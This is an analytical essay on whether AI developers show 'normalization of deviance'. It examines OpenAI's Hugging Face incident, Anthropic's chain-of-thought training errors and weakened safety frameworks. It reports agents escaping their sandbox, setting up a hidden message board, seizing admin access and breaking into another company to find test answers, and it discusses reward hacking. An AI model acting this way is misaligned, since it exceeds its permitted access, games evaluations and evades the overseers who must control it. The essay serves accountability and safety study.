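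They acknowledge that the full record needed to confirm normalization appears only after a disaster. What they have found so far is consistent with normalization, but it would also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They chose their historical cases for the quality of the investigations, so the cases cannot show how often such drift ends in failure. They add that AI developers are far more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour counts as an anomaly at all. They write that current practice becomes the baseline in a young industry, but then there may be no original standard from which anyone has departed.

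### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

One incident at OpenAI is a better test, because the company had set clear limits. In July 2026, agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the environments in which it had trained such agents allowed neither internet access nor contact between agents, so either was an anomaly by the company's own rules. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records how staff responded to the signs.

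| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The technical report does not say |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to agents in an evaluation that are using the message board and probing the network | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
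| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken control of the service hosting the board | Staff take the service offline, revoke credentials, block the known flaw and rebuild |
| 7 July | No new finding | Staff restart the evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin stopping the evaluation the same day |

The May observation seems not to have spread within OpenAI. The company admits that nobody had yet understood its broader implications, and that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board. Its explanation is close to a definition of structural secrecy: misbehaving agents do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognizing them may take several specialist teams.

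The decision of 27 June comes closest to an official acceptance of a known anomaly. Staff received a danger signal, acknowledged it, investigated it and let the work continue, much as in NASA's five-step cycle. But the technical report's account of that day gives no grounds for the advice and mentions no revised standard that later staff could cite. The responders also seem to have underestimated what they were accepting, because the agents had gained administrator access the day before and staff found evidence of this only on 5 July. News of the responders' discovery of the message board did not reach the leaders who took charge eight days later.

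OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours must trigger escalation and who may pause an evaluation. This suggests that the on-call staff used their own judgement in June. Unlike NASA's managers, who had a form for every exception, they may have had no specific rule for agents that got around their restrictions.

In early July the staff tried to repair the problem rather than accept it. They reported the flaw to the software's maker, and OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. As with NASA's tile repairs after foam loss, the cause remained. OpenAI had repaired a piece of software but had not changed the agents' tendency to look for forbidden routes around tasks they could not solve. Restarting after two days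 suggests haste, though nothing published shows that anyone expected the agents to escape again.

The last stage was mostly a failure of detection. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that their own agents were responsible until 20 July. They could not have accepted the intrusion, or knowingly traded it for speed, before they noticed it. Once they understood what had happened, they acted to stop it, and by 25 July they had halted all training of the model mainly responsible.

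OpenAI's account contains one decision that resembles an acceptance of risk, and it stood for eight days, but Vaughan's process depends on repetition. Reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task by cheating, is a likelier candidate for normalization. OpenAI calls it "a common problem in training and evaluations". *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods. If staff saw cheating all the time, they might have seen an agent looking for answers in forbidden places as routine, as NASA came to see eroded O-rings. This is a guess, because no published record shows how the responders reasoned on 27 June.

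### The warnings that did reach executives

In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (New York Times, 29 September 2026), Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported that two employees had e-mailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures.

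Of all the evidence about OpenAI, this exchange looks most like a knowing trade of safety for schedule. Structural secrecy cannot explain it, because the warnings reached the executives, who responded with a deadline. But it was amoral calculation only if the executives also understood the danger, and they may have thought it small. The warnings concerned monitoring in general, and the reporters do not say that the employees had seen the message board or predicted an attack on another company.

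OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to Yang Liang's (2026) Chinese account of the story for the news site DoNews. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognized that its safety work needed to improve faster, but these statements do not explain the reply about the release date.

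Outsiders can check little of OpenAI's account of its staff's decisions. OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out the May observation, the June decision and the repairs. In a September 2026 letter on a US Senate website, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited reporting that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit.

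There are also signs of ordinary secrecy, which Vaughan's term excludes. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose a similar incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki site, until Reuters had published the story. Some employees had known of it for weeks. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company later dismissed three people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The dismissals came too late to show what anyone believed in June. Whatever the reasons, they could make other employees more reluctant to raise future warnings.

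### Anthropic's repeated training error

Anthropic, a rival developer, repeated a mistake that looks at first like a clearer case of normalization. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training also scores this reasoning, the model may learn to make it look harmless, which makes it a poorer guide to what the model will do.

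Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases in which a model's reasoning was exposed to the scoring used in training. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have had no clear policy on whether to keep the two separate. A technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. A separate error exposed about 8% of the reasoning produced while training Claude Mythos Preview. That error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

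Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the smaller error. It estimates that a few hours of work would have exposed the larger error in the earlier models, and that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a fairly reliable check. It speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also praises Anthropic for reporting the errors openly, and does not consider the errors typical of the company's safety work, because Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on reading the models' reasoning.

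Anthropic found one fault in Opus 4 and missed a larger one of the same kind in the same model. This was a failure to learn from a warning, but repetition alone does not make it normalization of deviance. Anthropic seems to have had no settled standard for Opus 4 that it could relax, and nobody judged the later errors acceptable, because nobody knew about them while they were happening. It would become normalization if the company kept finding such exposure and decided each time that the amount was tolerable.

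### Poor precautions or management decisions?

Two other readings of the Hugging Face incident do not rely on the idea of a shifting standard. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. But they reject the view that companies need only apply thirty-year-old security practice, arguing that controlling agents is an unsolved problem that will get harder as the agents improve. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

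A company cannot have drifted away from adequate precautions if it never had them. A lack of adequate precautions explains the restart of 7 July well, since staff repaired the flaw they knew about and the agents found another. It explains 27 June less well, because by then staff could have stopped the evaluation without better controls, by switching it off, and they advised against doing so. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models during tests. That could mean the problem is hard, or that the whole industry had settled for weak precautions.

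In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) blame management for a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from the May observation to 29 July, when OpenAI found and shut down a last running copy of the models involved. They argue that talk of rogue agents helps the company by making a series of human decisions look like an unforeseeable accident. They see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable.

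The restart supports them, since OpenAI chose to resume two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its systems. Some of their wording overstates the evidence. They write that OpenAI "ignored" the May signs, although it is unclear who heard about them, and that staff had "overridden" the June alert, although the staff investigated it before letting the evaluation continue. Still, their case for holding OpenAI accountable does not depend on amoral calculation, because a company can also be at fault for missing a danger it should have recognized.

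## Are weakened safety commitments drift, learning or deliberate choice?

AI developers publish little about how their staff judge particular warnings, but they do publish their safety rules and the revisions to them. These rules, called safety frameworks, set out which model capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. The industry has few settled norms, so a company's first framework is the closest thing to an original standard. Critics argue that companies relax these rules as their models come close to triggering them, which shrinks the safety margin just when it starts to matter.

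### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach ASL-3, for example, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, and would then need stronger protection against theft and abuse. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

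The company set itself a numerical safety margin. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold, and it aimed to design tests that gave a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that just avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and reach only two-thirds of that level.

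If a test indicated danger before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test was too conservative. If it was, Anthropic would write a better test and amend the policy before resuming. It could substantially loosen the policy because of competition only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly for catastrophe. Anthropic added in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

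### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

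Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and Anthropic has not. It must now also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals, and seek outside review when it heavily redacts a report on its most capable models. It may defend a risky decision by arguing that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board, must both approve the decision.

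### Karnofsky's defence and Mowshowitz's criticism

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped devise such policies in 2023. He argues that they work when they set goals that are hard but achievable. The promise of ASL-3 safeguards, for instance, got many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on making its models harder to trick into helping with weapons. The next levels seemed to call for protection against state-backed hackers, which he thinks Anthropic could not have achieved in time without stopping or drastically slowing its work. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because any other conclusion would have required a slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic gave in to it.

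Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anyone. A company may lose the ability to show that a risk is low long before it can convince others that the risk is high. On this account, the revision reflected learning, but about policy design and politics rather than about how dangerous Anthropic's models were.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it, but still counts the change as a broken promise. He argues that people had relied on the policy and that their anger at a breach was what enforced it. He concludes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent".

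Anthropic's own statements support his view of what outsiders could expect. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said that it was "unilaterally adopting" its rules and called the pause perhaps their most notable aspect. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

He expects public goals to motivate staff without the threat of a pause, and a little evidence supports this. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapons safeguards in October, nearly three months early. But Anthropic both chose that goal and judged whether it had been met.

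### Exceptions for rivals, and generous readings

Anthropic had begun to widen its exception for competition well before 2026. A clause in the second version of the policy, which Mowshowitz quotes, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. It left this clause out of its list of that version's most notable changes.

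OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are substantive, but the clause still makes a rival's conduct part of the standard, much as NASA's reviewers came to compare O-ring damage with earlier damage instead of with the design.

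A company can also weaken a framework without changing its text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, whose article draws on The Midas Project's monitoring, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend). OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

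If OpenAI's reading is right, whether the safeguards are required depends on an ability that OpenAI cannot reliably detect, so not knowing whether a model has it counts in favour of release. The dispute resembles the one on the night before the Challenger launch, when Mulloy read a temperature limit as referring to the propellant. One generous reading is not normalization, but it would be a first step towards it if OpenAI cited it as a precedent for later models.

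Gallagher describes two other cases. Google released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. It first said its tests of the earlier model still applied, and later said it had run additional evaluations. Relying on an old review is close to what NASA did before flight 51-D. xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A week is too short for gradual drift, so this looks more like a decision to set the rule aside.

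### A test for telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish learning from normalization of deviance. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety. If it is normalizing deviance, they should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and exceptions for rivals should become more entrenched. The table applies this test to five of Anthropic's revisions, using the changelog in its policy and the update log in which Anthropic (2026) explains them.

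| Date | Change | Stricter or looser | Reason given | Nearest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of every three | Looser | The shorter interval led to rushed tests | The latest evaluations finish three days late |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Both | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels | Anthropic first activates ASL-3 safeguards that May |
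| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 eight days later |
| February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause; regular risk reports | Both, but looser on the main point | A lone pause could make the world less safe | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic reports that it is harder to rule out a danger threshold |
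| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter | None stated | None obvious |

Almost every row is open to dispute. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing a deadline, which looks like loosening a standard to fit a breach. But it published the breach, and its explanation that haste made the tests worse is plausible. The same internal review found that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates, because nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. The change was honest about the limits of the science, but it left outsiders with no figure to check.

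The timing of the May 2025 change suggests production pressure. But Anthropic may have been right to expect large-scale misuse to come from people tricking the model rather than from employees stealing it. To judge whether pressure drove the change, an outsider would need to know if Anthropic's security staff had reached that view before the release date gave the company a reason to favor it.

The stated reason for the February 2026 rewrite is competition, but the event closest to it in time was new information about safety. That information suggested greater danger, so a company responding to it alone should have tightened its rules. It may have had no bearing on the rewrite, though, because Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, says that early discussion of such a rewrite was widely visible to staff in January 2025.

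The test itself is also a problem, because developers release models so often that a revision will nearly always fall close to some competitive event. To avoid choosing the event that suits them, researchers would have to fix their list of events and the time window beforehand, and count the rival releases that no revision followed. Barkett and colleagues' prediction about exceptions for rivals is easier to check, and it holds for Anthropic, whose emergency clause in 2023 became a clause about competitors in 2024 and a central principle in 2026.

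### Can a company normalize deviance in public?

The case against calling version 3.0 normalization is that Vaughan described a shift that insiders did not notice, whereas Anthropic's staff discussed this change for a year, its board approved it, and the company published its reasons. Newspapers also reported that Anthropic had weakened its promises. In the terms of Vaughan's debate with her critics, this was a deliberate choice. Whether it was also amoral calculation depends on motive. Anthropic says it wants to reduce the total danger from AI, but the choice also protects its business, and the published record does not show which of these motivated it.

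However, NASA's engineers also wrote down their reasons each time they accepted O-ring damage, and their managers signed the waivers. They didn't notice how far those decisions had together shifted the standard. Announcing that a rule has been relaxed therefore doesn't protect against normalization if the relaxed rule becomes the starting point for the next change.

Something like this may have happened to the word "commitment". In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. When the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments were not firm, Thomas replied that he did not think there had been a discrete point, and that the company's early statements had sounded far more ironclad than they should have. Chris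 Painter of METR had a similar worry about the future, saying that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

Recent events count against the most pessimistic reading. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Mowshowitz had pledged in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. This pause is a few days old and concerns release rather than training, so it does not yet meet his condition. But it does show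 that Anthropic can hold models back without a binding promise to do so.

### Remedies, and what each would interrupt

Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules will not be enough, because normalization works through people who follow rules. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, adds that a company cannot install a safety culture as if it were a component. The paper takes this point from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often treat culture like an operating system. It argues that safety culture grows out of an organization's history, incentives and distribution of power. NASA's experience after Challenger supports this view, because the safety office it created lacked real independence.

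A company could interrupt the build-up of precedents by checking every revision against its original standard. Anthropic records how each policy differs from the previous one, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes since the last such report. These lists show only the small changes from one version to the next. A comparison with the 2023 text would show the total change and oblige the company to defend it. Californian law does not require this comparison. Gallagher notes that the law makes developers publish a framework and follow it, but does not stop them from weakening it. The original standard may have been wrong, as Karnofsky believes, but then the company should be able to explain why.

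Requiring positive evidence of safety would prevent the reversal of the burden of proof that Lund described at Thiokol. Barkett and colleagues want developers to release models in stages and to justify each stage with fresh evidence, treating earlier uneventful releases as "precedent rather than proof". This is harder to apply when the evidence is unclear. Since 2024 Anthropic had required a positive case that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds. By February 2026 it admitted that ruling out the threshold for automating AI research was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold and published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Supporters of a strict burden of proof have to accept that doubt of this kind would stop a release, possibly for a long time and for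 a danger that turns out to be small.

Production pressure acts most directly on the person who approves a launch. Barkett and colleagues would therefore give safety staff the power to call a halt that managers facing a deadline could not override, similar to the independent authority the Columbia board proposed. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision. Kroll and colleagues point to a partial precedent in how large technology companies prevent outages. Engineers and executives agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and when a service exceeds that limit, they delay new features. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately made difficult. The arrangement works because reliability serves the company's long-term interest. Where safety does not serve that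 interest, Kroll and colleagues think pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

Written answers to dissent would counter structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues want companies to document each safety objection, reply to it in writing and pass it upwards by a route that avoids the managers under pressure to release. Such a rule would have obliged someone at Marshall to answer Leon Ray's memos about the O-ring joint, though not to agree with him. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the dissent as a formality. They argue that an organization must decide beforehand which concerns will be decisive, or it will reopen the argument every time.

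Outside investigation could catch a pattern of accepted anomalies before it ends in disaster. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them thoroughly. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR mostly asks what drove the agents' behaviour and which training produced it. To detect normalization, investigators would also have to ask why staff let an evaluation continue and which earlier incidents they had in mind when they judged this one acceptable.
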